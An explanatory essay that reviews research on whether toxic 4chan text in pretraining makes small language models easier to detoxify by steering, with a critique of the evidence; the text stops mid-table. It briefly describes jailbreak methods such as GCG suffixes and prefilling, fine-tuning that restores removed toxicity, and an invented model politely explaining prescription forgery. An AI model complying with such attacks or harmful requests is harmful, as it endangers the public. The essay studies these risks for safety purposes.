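# Does mixing toxic web text into pretraining data make language models better behaved?

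## The claim, and what "better behaved" can mean

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text contains slurs, insults and threats, which the model can learn to reproduce, so developers usually try to remove toxic pages before training. Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard questioned this practice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a cleaned web corpus mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Straight after this training, the version with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the version trained on clean text alone, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a 100-point toxicity scale. When the researchers then applied a technique that suppresses toxicity while a model writes, the 4chan version became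 the less toxic of the two, scoring 2.6 against 19.8 at the strongest setting.

Which of the two models is better behaved depends on when they are tested. It also depends on what the test measures, because a toxicity score covers only one kind of bad behaviour.

### From web text to a finished model

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. Li and colleagues did this over 20 to 26 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models use. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. It has not yet been trained to answer questions or to decline them. Given the first half of an abusive post, it will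 tend to continue the abuse.

Developers filter text before pretraining in several ways. The crudest filter is a blocklist. The developers of C4, the clean corpus in the Harvard experiment, removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities. Others, including the developers of the Falcon models, block whole websites by address, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports. A third method uses a toxicity classifier to score each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen cut-off. When Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) applied one such classifier to C4 in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a lenient cut-off of 0.95 removed 2% of the data and a strict one of 0.3 removed 39%.

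Quality filters, which are easy to confuse with toxicity filters, keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, books or some other respected source. They don't look specifically for offensive language. In Longpre and colleagues' data, books scored high on both quality and profanity, and models trained on quality-filtered text produced more toxic output than models trained on the unfiltered data.

Post-training is what developers do after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the base model further on example prompts with good answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the model on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

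Steering, also known as inference-time intervention, changes no parameters at all. It is the technique behind the reversal in the Harvard result, so the steps are worth having:

1. Researchers run toxic and harmless texts through the model and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. They do this for each attention head, a small component that carries information from earlier words to later ones.
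2. For each head they fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic from harmless text using only those activations. A probe that succeeds supplies a direction along which the activations vary with toxicity.
3. While the model writes, they shift the activations of the most accurate heads along that direction, towards the harmless side.

Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so anyone who has them can run the base model without it.

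Steering is one of several families of detoxification methods. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) groups the others into methods that update the model's parameters and methods that control its choice of words as it generates text. Researchers also combine these methods. In *CausalDetox* (2026), fine-tuning 18 attention heads of LLaMA-3-8B lowered its toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.220, and adding steering lowered it to 0.169.

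### Four outcomes

The studies that bear on the 4chan result measure four things, and a change in the pretraining data can move them in different directions.

- Toxicity of the base model: how offensive its continuations are straight after pretraining.
- Toxicity after post-training or steering, which is closer to what a user would meet.
- Refusal of harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Researchers test this with plain requests, then under attack, and sometimes again after benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on harmless data such as school mathematics, which can wear away safety training.
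- Recognition: how well the model can tell toxic text from harmless text. A company that wants a model for content moderation needs this one most.

An invented example shows how the same data can improve a model on some of these measures and worsen it on others. A company pretrains two copies of a small model, one on filtered web text and one on the same text plus an archive of a hate forum. Given the opening "The new family next door", the forum copy more often continues with an insult. It is also better at flagging a coded insult that contains no swearword. The company then steers both copies, and now the forum copy writes more politely. When a user asks how to forge a prescription, the filtered copy declines, but the forum copy politely explains the method in full. Its answer gets a toxicity score near zero because it contains nothing rude. The forum data has made this model worse on base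 toxicity and refusal, and better on toxicity after steering and recognition.

Real models can also do well on one measure and badly on another. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the models pretrained on strictly toxicity-filtered data generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. Refusals can also weaken from one stage of training to the next. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary model with one pretrained on rewritten and labelled unsafe text. Before safety training, the ordinary model completed harmful prompts 44% of the time and the other model 11%. Safety training brought both rates close to zero, so a tester would have seen no difference at that point. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%, compared with roughly 8% for the other.

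### How the tests work

Most of the toxicity scores in this literature come from Perspective API, a free online classifier run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition concerns manners, so the polite forger above passes. The classifier returns a number from 0 to 1, which some papers, including the Harvard one, multiply by 100. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Their own labels matched the classifier's on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 machine-written texts. They also warn that it gives too high a score to text that merely mentions a minority.

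Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, with no new usage requests after February. Anyone who repeats the 4chan experiment next year will have to score the output with a different classifier, so the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of 100,000 sentence openings. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model continues each opening 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. The researchers report the worst score for each opening, averaged across openings, and the share of openings where at least one of the 25 continuations reached 0.5. For GPT-2, an early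 OpenAI model, that share was 88% for toxic openings and 48% for harmless ones. Both measures rise with the number of continuations, so they are comparable between papers only where the procedure was the same. Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the openings and report a single score from 0 to 100.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to train and test toxicity classifiers, because existing ones tended to flag any mention of a minority and to miss insults phrased in clean language. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic and half benign. About 98% contain no slur or swearword. Later researchers also used the statements as prompts and scored what a model wrote next. The 4chan paper uses the statements both ways, so "performance on ToxiGen" can mean how well a model recognizes toxic text in one of its charts and how toxic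 its output is in another. A high number is good in the first case and bad in the second.

Two more measures have nothing to do with rudeness. Cross-entropy loss tracks how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and researchers use it to see what detoxification has broken. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. In the Harvard experiment the clean model started at 2.60, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 13 for the correct token. Strong steering raised its loss to 2.88, or about 1 in 18. A toxicity score means little without this number beside it, since a model steered into producing mush would also stop insulting people.

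Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which a model produces harmful output. It depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Tsinghua University, ranks the tests by difficulty. Direct requests are the easiest to resist. All three models it compared had a rate near zero on them, so these requests no longer separate one safety-trained model from another. Attacks on the input are harder to resist. An algorithm known as GCG searches for prompt wording that makes the model comply instead of refusing, and a "prefilling" attack starts the model's answer with words such as "Sure, here is". Attacks that fine-tune the model, on harmless data or on openly harmful examples, are the hardest to resist.

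Results also depend on how successful attacks are counted. The Tsinghua group reports both how often the model's reply lacked a stock refusal phrase and how often another model classified the reply as complying with the unsafe request. A gibberish reply counts as a successful attack on the first measure but should not on the second.

### Three versions of the claim

People who cite the 4chan result may have any of three claims in mind, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

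The weakest claim, the drawback claim, is that removing all unsafe text has drawbacks. Supporting it requires training the same model with and without a filter and finding that something other than base toxicity gets worse, preferably with equal amounts of training data. There is already decent evidence for it. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filtering at a cut-off of 0.5 lowered their models' question-answering performance by about 2% on average, though they acknowledge that the smaller dataset may be the cause. Maini and colleagues found that training only on the very safest text raised the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning from 38.8% to 43.8%. Filters can also remove more text about some groups than others. In the sample that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, the obscenity list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming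 Western men. Even if all of this is true, a developer could still choose to exclude 4chan posts, and might recover what filtering loses by rewriting unsafe pages instead of dropping them.

The stronger detoxification claim is that some toxic text in pretraining makes later detoxification work better. The Harvard experiment was designed to test this claim. The test requires models that differ only in their toxic share, the percentage of pretraining data from a toxic source, and the same detoxification method must be applied to each. The models should also be compared at equal cross-entropy loss, because otherwise a lower toxicity score might just reflect more damage to the model. Detoxification can be done by SFT, DPO, prompting or steering, so a benefit with one method doesn't establish a benefit with the others, and claims about refusal would need separate evidence.

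The policy claim is that developers should add toxic text on purpose. This is justified only if the detoxification claim holds for models of the size that companies release, after the post-training those companies use. The gain must also survive attack and benign fine-tuning, and be larger than what a developer could get by labelling or rewriting the toxic text. Adding toxic text does make the base model more toxic, which matters most when the developer publishes the parameters, because anyone can then remove the steering.

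Li and colleagues move between the last two claims. In their introduction they promise "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. In their conclusion they more cautiously advise developers to treat the choice of pretraining data as an empirical question. They found that a 10% share of toxic data worked best for their small model, but they tell practitioners to find their own figure by experiment and advise against 25%, the highest share they tried. The technology news site The Decoder was less careful. It reported that models exposed to 4chan data "and then fine-tuned" were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The paper's jailbreak test used steering, not fine-tuning, and without steering the 4chan model was no more robust than the clean one.

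## Theory: why seeing toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

One would expect a model that has read more abuse to be harder to clean up, not easier. Li and colleagues explain their opposite result by the way a network stores concepts. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model tracks more concepts than it has dimensions to store them in, so concepts have to share space.
2. A concept that is rare in the training data gets a poor place, close to concepts that have nothing to do with it.
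3. Steering against the rare concept therefore disturbs its neighbours, and the model's writing suffers.
4. More examples give the concept a cleaner direction, so steering can remove more of it before the damage becomes too great.

According to this theory, filtering makes toxicity harder to remove later because it makes toxicity rare in the training data. Experiments on very small networks support the claims about shared space and rare concepts. The claims about steering need evidence from real language models, and most such evidence so far is about concepts other than toxicity.

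### Concepts as directions

One can picture a model's activations at any one point as a position in a space that has one dimension for each activation. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the text that the activations track, such as being in French or being an insult. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the activations are roughly a weighted sum of those directions:

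activations ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present.

Toxicity fits this picture at least in part. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on the activations of GPT2-medium that distinguished toxic from harmless online comments with 94% accuracy. The vocabulary items closest to the probe's direction were mostly obscenities. Subtracting that direction from the model's last layer lowered its toxicity score on 1,199 especially provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.245 on Perspective's 0-to-1 scale. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which rises and falls with cross-entropy loss, went up from 21.7 to 23.6.

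### More features than dimensions

A researcher could change one feature without affecting the rest if all features lay at right angles to one another, but a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The researchers trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When five features were nearly always present, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

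The price is interference. Because the directions overlap, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. For a simplified, purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as approximately

loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows as their directions overlap. A linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference always costs at least as much as the extra feature is worth. A network with a step that sets negative values to zero can gain, since that step filters out small amounts of interference. Rare features also seldom occur together, so they seldom get in each other's way.

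The more common a feature is, the more room it gets. Elhage and colleagues started from the pentagon, with each feature present 5% of the time, and changed the frequency of only one feature. The other four directions moved away from it when it became more common and closer to it when it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution left it out, and the other four formed two pairs of opposite directions.

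This is the closest thing to a foundation for the 4chan argument. Here, a feature's frequency matters only relative to that of competing features, regardless of the absolute number of examples. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks.

### Measuring the crowding

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

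Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j other than i

The v's are vectors of length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two of them, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. The definition takes the absolute value because a feature that points in exactly the opposite direction is just as hard to leave unchanged.

Steering against toxicity can damage other features whose directions overlap with the toxicity direction. Pushing the activations a distance α along the toxicity direction vᵢ also moves them α × (vᵢ · vⱼ) along the direction vⱼ of feature j, where vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap. A push of 10 units against toxicity therefore moves the neighbouring feature by 8 units if the overlap is 0.8, but by only 1 if it is 0.1.

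Reducing one feature's entanglement can also increase that of the others. If three features in a plane are evenly spread, any two of their lines meet at 60 degrees and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the third feature's entanglement drops to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94.

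A result known as the Welch bound limits how well any arrangement can do. With N features in M dimensions, and N larger than M, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three features in a plane, this gives √(1/4) = 0.5, the same value as in the even arrangement. For the toy experiment described below, which has 12 features in 4 dimensions, it gives √(8/44), or about 0.43.

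In a model of realistic size the bound is far lower, because it can never exceed 1/√M for any number of features. Li and colleagues give the width of their Olmo-1B models as 1,024, which puts that ceiling at about 0.03. They steer individual attention heads, which have only 64 dimensions each at 16 heads per layer, so the ceiling there is 0.125. The bound alone therefore gives no reason to think that a real model must represent toxicity close to unrelated concepts. If features are crowded at that size, it's because training doesn't find the arrangement that spaces them farthest apart, and only measurements on real models can show whether this happens.

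### The toy experiment

To see whether more data makes a feature less entangled, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers, the kind of network that language models use. The training text came from three cyclic Markov chains. Each chain runs through the same four symbols in its own fixed order, for instance A-B-C-D and round again in one chain and A-C-B-D in another. A chain yields four distinct sequences, and the researchers counted each sequence as a feature, which makes 12. The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of only four dimensions. (The residual stream is the running set of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.)

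One of the three chains supplied less text than the other two. The researchers varied how much less it supplied and trained the network 10 times on each mixture, from different random starting points. They used probes to find the feature directions, then computed the entanglement of each.

Features from the two chains with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the Welch minimum, so these networks were far from the ideal packing. Features from the scarce chain started out more entangled, but as their share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached that of the others.

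That is decent evidence that rarity makes a feature more entangled, at least in a network this cramped. It is weaker evidence about 4chan, because the experiment only makes a rare feature as common as its neighbours. It doesn't show what happens when one kind of text becomes much more common than the rest, which may well be the case when a single forum supplies a tenth of the training data. Toxicity also may not be very rare in C4, since even the most lenient classifier cut-off that Longpre and colleagues tried removed 2% of the dataset. The toy experiment also didn't test steering, so the idea that a less entangled feature is easier to suppress remains an inference from the geometry.

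### Frequency in real language models

Li and colleagues cite one study that ties frequency to geometry in full-sized models. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear transformation for each of 24 factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Each transformation was meant to map the model's activations for any subject to its activations for the right answer. They then used it to edit the model's activations, for example to make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. They call the success rate of these edits "causality". This is close to what steering requires because, unlike a probe's accuracy, it measures whether a linear change to the activations alters the output.

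Causality rose with the number of times the subject and object had appeared together in the pretraining text (a correlation of 0.82). It correlated less strongly with mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training.

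Models could be familiar with rare relations that still resisted linear editing. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Given a few worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality, the success rate of linear edits, was 44%. The 4chan argument depends on this pattern, in which a model can handle a concept that nobody can easily adjust.

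Applying this result to toxicity has two problems. Merullo and colleagues deliberately left non-factual concepts for later work, and they observed a correlation in existing models without changing any training data. The thresholds are also very small compared with the amount of data in the 4chan experiment. In a corpus of 20 billion tokens, 4,000 occurrences is one in every 5 million tokens. If toxicity had a similar threshold, the insults remaining in C4 would exceed it many times over, and adding billions of tokens from 4chan would be pointless. A defender could reply that toxicity consists of many narrower features, such as particular coded slurs, each rare in filtered text. That's plausible, but neither study counts how often such features occur.

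The case for adding toxic text depends on whether the relevant frequency is relative, as in the pentagon, or absolute, as in these thresholds. If it is relative, a developer can't make up for filtering by training for longer. But if it is absolute, training on a hundred times as much filtered text will show the model a hundred times as many of the insults that slipped through, leaving little reason to add more. OLMo-7B has a lower threshold than OLMo-1B, which hints that larger models need fewer examples too, though Merullo and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from three models.

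Other theoretical work suggests that a rare feature may be less disadvantaged than the pentagon implies. Without superposition, the simplified networks in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) learned features one after another, at rates that depended on the data. With superposition, the features mixed and the networks learned them at similar rates. However, this result is about how fast features are learned, not how clean their final directions are.

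Overlap also isn't always harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text. Unlike the features in the original toy models, real words are correlated, and the networks used those correlations. For example, "December" overlapped with "Christmas", and its presence helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" correctly. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with the surrounding words than in isolation.

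Toxicity is correlated with anger and profanity, so some of its overlap with them may help a model recognize an insult. The entanglement measure doesn't distinguish this kind of overlap from overlap with an unrelated subject such as chemistry. A high value therefore doesn't prove that steering will do damage, and a low value may mean the model has lost a useful association. One finding by Prieto and colleagues does favour the 4chan argument. In one of their networks, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout.

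### From a clean direction to easy steering

A direction that separates toxic from harmless text, even perfectly, is useful for steering only if pushing the activations along it changes what the model writes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares 24 families of concepts and finds that steering works when a concept's direction lines up with the final step that turns activations into words. Some concepts were present in the activations but not lined up with that step, and steering them had no effect. So the better toxicity probes that Li and colleagues obtained after adding 4chan text are encouraging, but they don't show that toxicity became easier to steer away.

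Researchers often compute a steering direction from pairs of texts that differ in one respect, subtracting the activations of one text from those of the other and averaging the differences. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 datasets, steering also worked better where the individual differences pointed the same way. This offers the theory a more specific mechanism than "less crowding". A model that has read thousands of varied insults may respond to all of them similarly, whereas one that has read few may respond to each differently.

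There is also some evidence that exposure matters. According to *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), models become steerable for different concepts at different points in pretraining. This could be because some concepts appear more often in the training data, but it could equally be because some are harder to learn.

### Bypassed, not removed

Li and colleagues were partly inspired by Lee and colleagues' findings on DPO. After finding the toxicity direction in GPT2-medium, Lee's team trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its parameters barely changed. Each part of the network, including the vectors that make toxic words more probable when activated, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the model's activations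 just enough to trigger these vectors less often. DPO had bypassed the vectors without removing them, and the researchers could restore the original level of toxicity with a small edit.

A later paper co-written by Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrects part of this account. It repeated the analysis on GPT-2 and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lower activation of the toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer, of which slightly more than half moved the model away from toxicity and the others towards it. The parameters again barely changed, so the idea of a bypass still holds, but the bypass is spread through the network.

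Yang and colleagues also compared DPO with subtracting a single toxicity direction at a strength chosen to preserve writing quality. DPO did better in all four models. In Mistral-7B, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.507 to 0.191, while subtraction lowered it only to 0.350. One direction evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a model's output toxic, so making that direction cleaner can solve only part of the problem.

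Li and colleagues argue that if post-training can only bypass what a model knows about toxicity, not erase it, developers might as well strengthen that knowledge so that the model is better at detecting when its own output is toxic. But the same finding supports the opposite conclusion, because an attacker or a careless round of fine-tuning can restore whatever post-training leaves in place, and strengthening the model's knowledge of toxicity leaves more to restore. Both conclusions can be true, since the added knowledge could make a model less toxic while the detoxification works and more toxic after it fails. Lee and colleagues studied a single pretrained model and didn't vary its data, so their results can't show how large either effect is.

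### What the theory predicts

The obvious alternative to the crowding theory is an imitation account, in which a model produces text like its pretraining data and a given detoxification method removes about the same fraction of toxicity from any model. If so, more toxic text in pretraining should lead to more toxic output both before and after detoxification. The two theories differ on several points that an experiment could test.

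- At low toxic shares, toxicity after steering should fall as the share rises, even though the base model gets worse. This should hold at equal cross-entropy loss and across a range of steering strengths. One strength isn't enough, because in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) the success rate in three small models first rose and then fell as the push got stronger, so two models may each have a different best setting.
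- The gain should be specific to toxicity. An equal amount of extra text from a polite forum shouldn't produce it. Steering an unrelated feature, such as formality, shouldn't become easier either, and might become harder if toxicity has taken up room that other features were using.
- Steering should benefit more than DPO does, since DPO spreads its changes over the whole network and doesn't depend on one clean direction.
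- The gain should shrink in larger models, which have more dimensions and seem to need fewer examples.

Some tests can't distinguish between the two accounts. For example, both predict that without steering, the model trained on more 4chan text will be more toxic.

The crowding theory can also explain why the benefit should shrink as the toxic share grows. Li and colleagues saw toxicity after steering rise again beyond a 10% share, but they offer no mechanism. The toxicity that remains after steering is the base model's toxicity multiplied by the fraction that steering fails to remove. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained without toxic text scores 40 and steering removes half, which leaves 20. At a moderate toxic share, the base score is 50, but the direction is much cleaner and steering removes 80%, which leaves 10. At a high share, the base score is 60 and steering removes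 82%, which leaves 10.8. Once the direction is about as clean as it can get, more toxic pages raise the base score without making the toxicity easier to remove.

Too much toxic text might make the toxicity direction less distinct. Elhage and colleagues found that features that regularly occur together end up side by side when there isn't room to keep them at right angles, and merge into one when there is even less room. In a model that gets a fifth of its text from 4chan, toxicity could become tied to politics or forum slang. The toy transformer can't show whether this happens, because its scarce chain never became more common than the others. The imitation account also predicts more toxicity at high shares, so only the initial fall, at low shares, would count as evidence for the crowding theory.

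## The 4chan experiment: design and results

Li and colleagues found that steered models at first became less toxic as the share of 4chan text increased, as the crowding theory predicts. On ToxiGen prompts, toxicity fell as the share went from 0% to 10%, then rose again, but it stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan text. How far this supports the theory depends on whether the steering was equally strong in the models being compared, and on which test is used.

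### Twelve small models

Li and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, prepared six training mixtures with the same amount of C4 and a 4chan share of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. Keeping C4 constant meant that no model could do worse merely because it was trained on less clean text. But models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, from 20.1 billion tokens for the clean mixture to 25.7 billion for the most toxic one. The percentages must be approximate, since the extra 5.6 billion tokens are 22% of the largest mixture, not 25%. At a share of 10%, the 4chan text came to roughly 2 billion tokens.

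The researchers trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds. Each run took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Two runs can reveal a very unstable result but give only a poor estimate of how much the results vary. The researchers call the 25% share exaggerated and included it only to make sure the best share fell inside the range they tested.

The 4chan text came from an archive of 134.5 million posts that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected for *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The posts are from the site's Politically Incorrect board and date from June 2016 to November 2019. Only 37% of them scored above 0.5 when Papasavva and colleagues ran them through Perspective, a toxicity classifier, although Li and colleagues treat the archive as almost completely toxic. If toxic posts are about as long as the others, 4chan posts that Perspective would count as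 toxic make up only about 4% of a mixture with 10% 4chan text. The other posts are political argument, slang and chatter, along with some abuse too coded for the classifier to detect.

Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues trained the original OLMo-1B on 2 trillion tokens (*OLMo*, 2024), about 80 to 100 times as many as were used for the Harvard models. Its successor, OLMo 2 1B, was trained on 4 trillion (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

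The size of the Harvard models is also uncertain. The released OLMo-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, but Li and colleagues describe their models as having 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 16 attention heads per layer. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the same dimensions for a model with 410 million parameters. Either the researchers misreported the dimensions, or their models have less than half the billion parameters that the name implies. The second possibility would matter for the theory, because features should be more crowded in a narrower network.

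### The base models

Without detoxification, models trained with a larger share of 4chan text produced more toxic output, at least up to a share of 20%. The model trained with 10% 4chan text scored about 8 points higher for toxicity than the clean model on ToxiGen prompts and about 15 points higher on RealToxicityPrompts.

The models got better at recognizing toxic text as the toxic share of their pretraining data rose, all the way to 25%. To test this, the researchers gave each base model four worked examples and then asked it whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, yes or no. Annotators working for Hartvigsen and colleagues had rated the statements from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any rating above 2.5 as toxic.

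General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on eight common benchmarks was 51% or 52% at every share of 4chan data. Groeneveld and colleagues report that the released OLMo-1B averaged 60.4% on the same benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are too hard for such weak models to reveal much damage. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, every model scored 25% or 26%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy changed most on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it was 58% for the clean model, 50% at a 10% share and 57% at 20%. That looks more like noise than an effect of the data.

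The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare models trained on equal numbers of tokens, so a model trained on more 4chan text was trained on less C4. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.1% at a 10% share and 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Li and colleagues say in the main text that a moderate amount of toxic data "can enhance general capability", but in the appendix they describe the effect on MMLU as minimal. The appendix's description is safer, because the largest gain was 1.6 points.

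### What the probes measured

To see whether 4chan text changed how the models represent toxicity, the researchers ran 8,960 ToxiGen texts through them and recorded every attention head's activations at the last token. For each of the 384 heads in a model (24 layers of 16), they fitted a linear probe on four-fifths of the texts and measured its accuracy on the rest. They report this comparison only for the clean model and the 25% model, not for the 10% model used in most of their later results.

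The average probe was about one point more accurate in the 4chan model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points). The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy. Li and colleagues consider this more important than the average, because steering uses only the best heads.

The confidence interval is narrower than the evidence warrants. All 384 heads in a model belong to one network and processed the same texts, so they aren't independent observations, and the interval doesn't measure how much the gain would vary between newly trained models. An interval that narrow and that far from zero would also normally have a p-value much smaller than the reported 0.0002, so the two figures may come from different tests.

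The probes measure separability, meaning how well a linear boundary through a head's activations divides toxic from harmless texts. Measuring entanglement in these models would have required finding directions for other features, such as anger or politics, and calculating how far they overlap with toxicity. The researchers did this only in the toy transformer, yet they conclude that the larger models developed "less entangled features for toxicity".

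A direction can separate toxic from harmless text because it tracks something else that correlates with toxicity. There are signs of this in the researchers' second probing test, in which they trained new probes on online comments and listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in each model. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid", "worst" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", which aren't insults in themselves. Jews were the fifth most frequently named entity in Papasavva and colleagues' archive, so the direction may partly track whom the board's users talk about. The clean model's list has the same problem, since it includes "Gay".

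Separability also doesn't fully explain the steering results. Models kept getting better at distinguishing toxic from harmless text up to a toxic share of 25%, but toxicity after steering was lowest at 10%, so something else must have made the higher shares worse.

### The steering algorithm

The steering method came from the same laboratory. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it to make LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, answer questions more truthfully. In the 4chan experiment, the researchers steered the 30 heads with the most accurate toxicity probes, about 8% of the total. For each of those heads, the steps are:

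1. Find a direction θ that points from toxic towards harmless text. One option is the direction the probe has learned. Another is the difference between the head's average activations on harmless texts and on toxic ones.
2. Calculate σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.
3. Each time the model predicts a token, add α × σ × θ to the head's output, where α is a strength that the researchers choose.

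As a formula, the steered attention step in layer l is

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σ Qₕ(Attₕ(Pₕxₗ) + ασₕθₕ)

where the sum runs over the heads h in that layer. Here xₗ is the residual stream that enters the layer, and Pₕ converts it into the smaller space in which head h works. Attₕ is the head's normal operation of gathering information from earlier tokens, and Qₕ converts the result back. For heads outside the selected set, θ is zero, which leaves an ordinary attention step.

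Steering adds the same term at every token, whether or not the model is about to write something toxic, so it can damage harmless text too. Because the term is constant, a developer could also build it permanently into the model's parameters as what Li, Patel and colleagues call a bias term.

The choice of direction affects both the quality of the answers and the model's cross-entropy loss. In LLaMA-7B, using the difference between averages as the direction raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%, but raised the loss from 2.16 to 2.41. The probe's direction raised both by less, to 34.8% and 2.21. Li and colleagues don't specify which direction they used against toxicity.

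### Results after detoxification

The researchers steered each model at three strengths, weak (α = 4), medium (α = 8) and strong (α = 12). They also tried a prompt that asked for respectful, unbiased and non-toxic output. They had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, scored the continuations with Perspective, and measured loss on a sample of ordinary web pages.

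The table compares the clean model with the 10% model. Lower is better in every column, and RTP stands for RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model because it had the lowest toxicity on ToxiGen after steering, so its ToxiGen results probably look slightly better than they would in a fresh experiment.

| Detoxification | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
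|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
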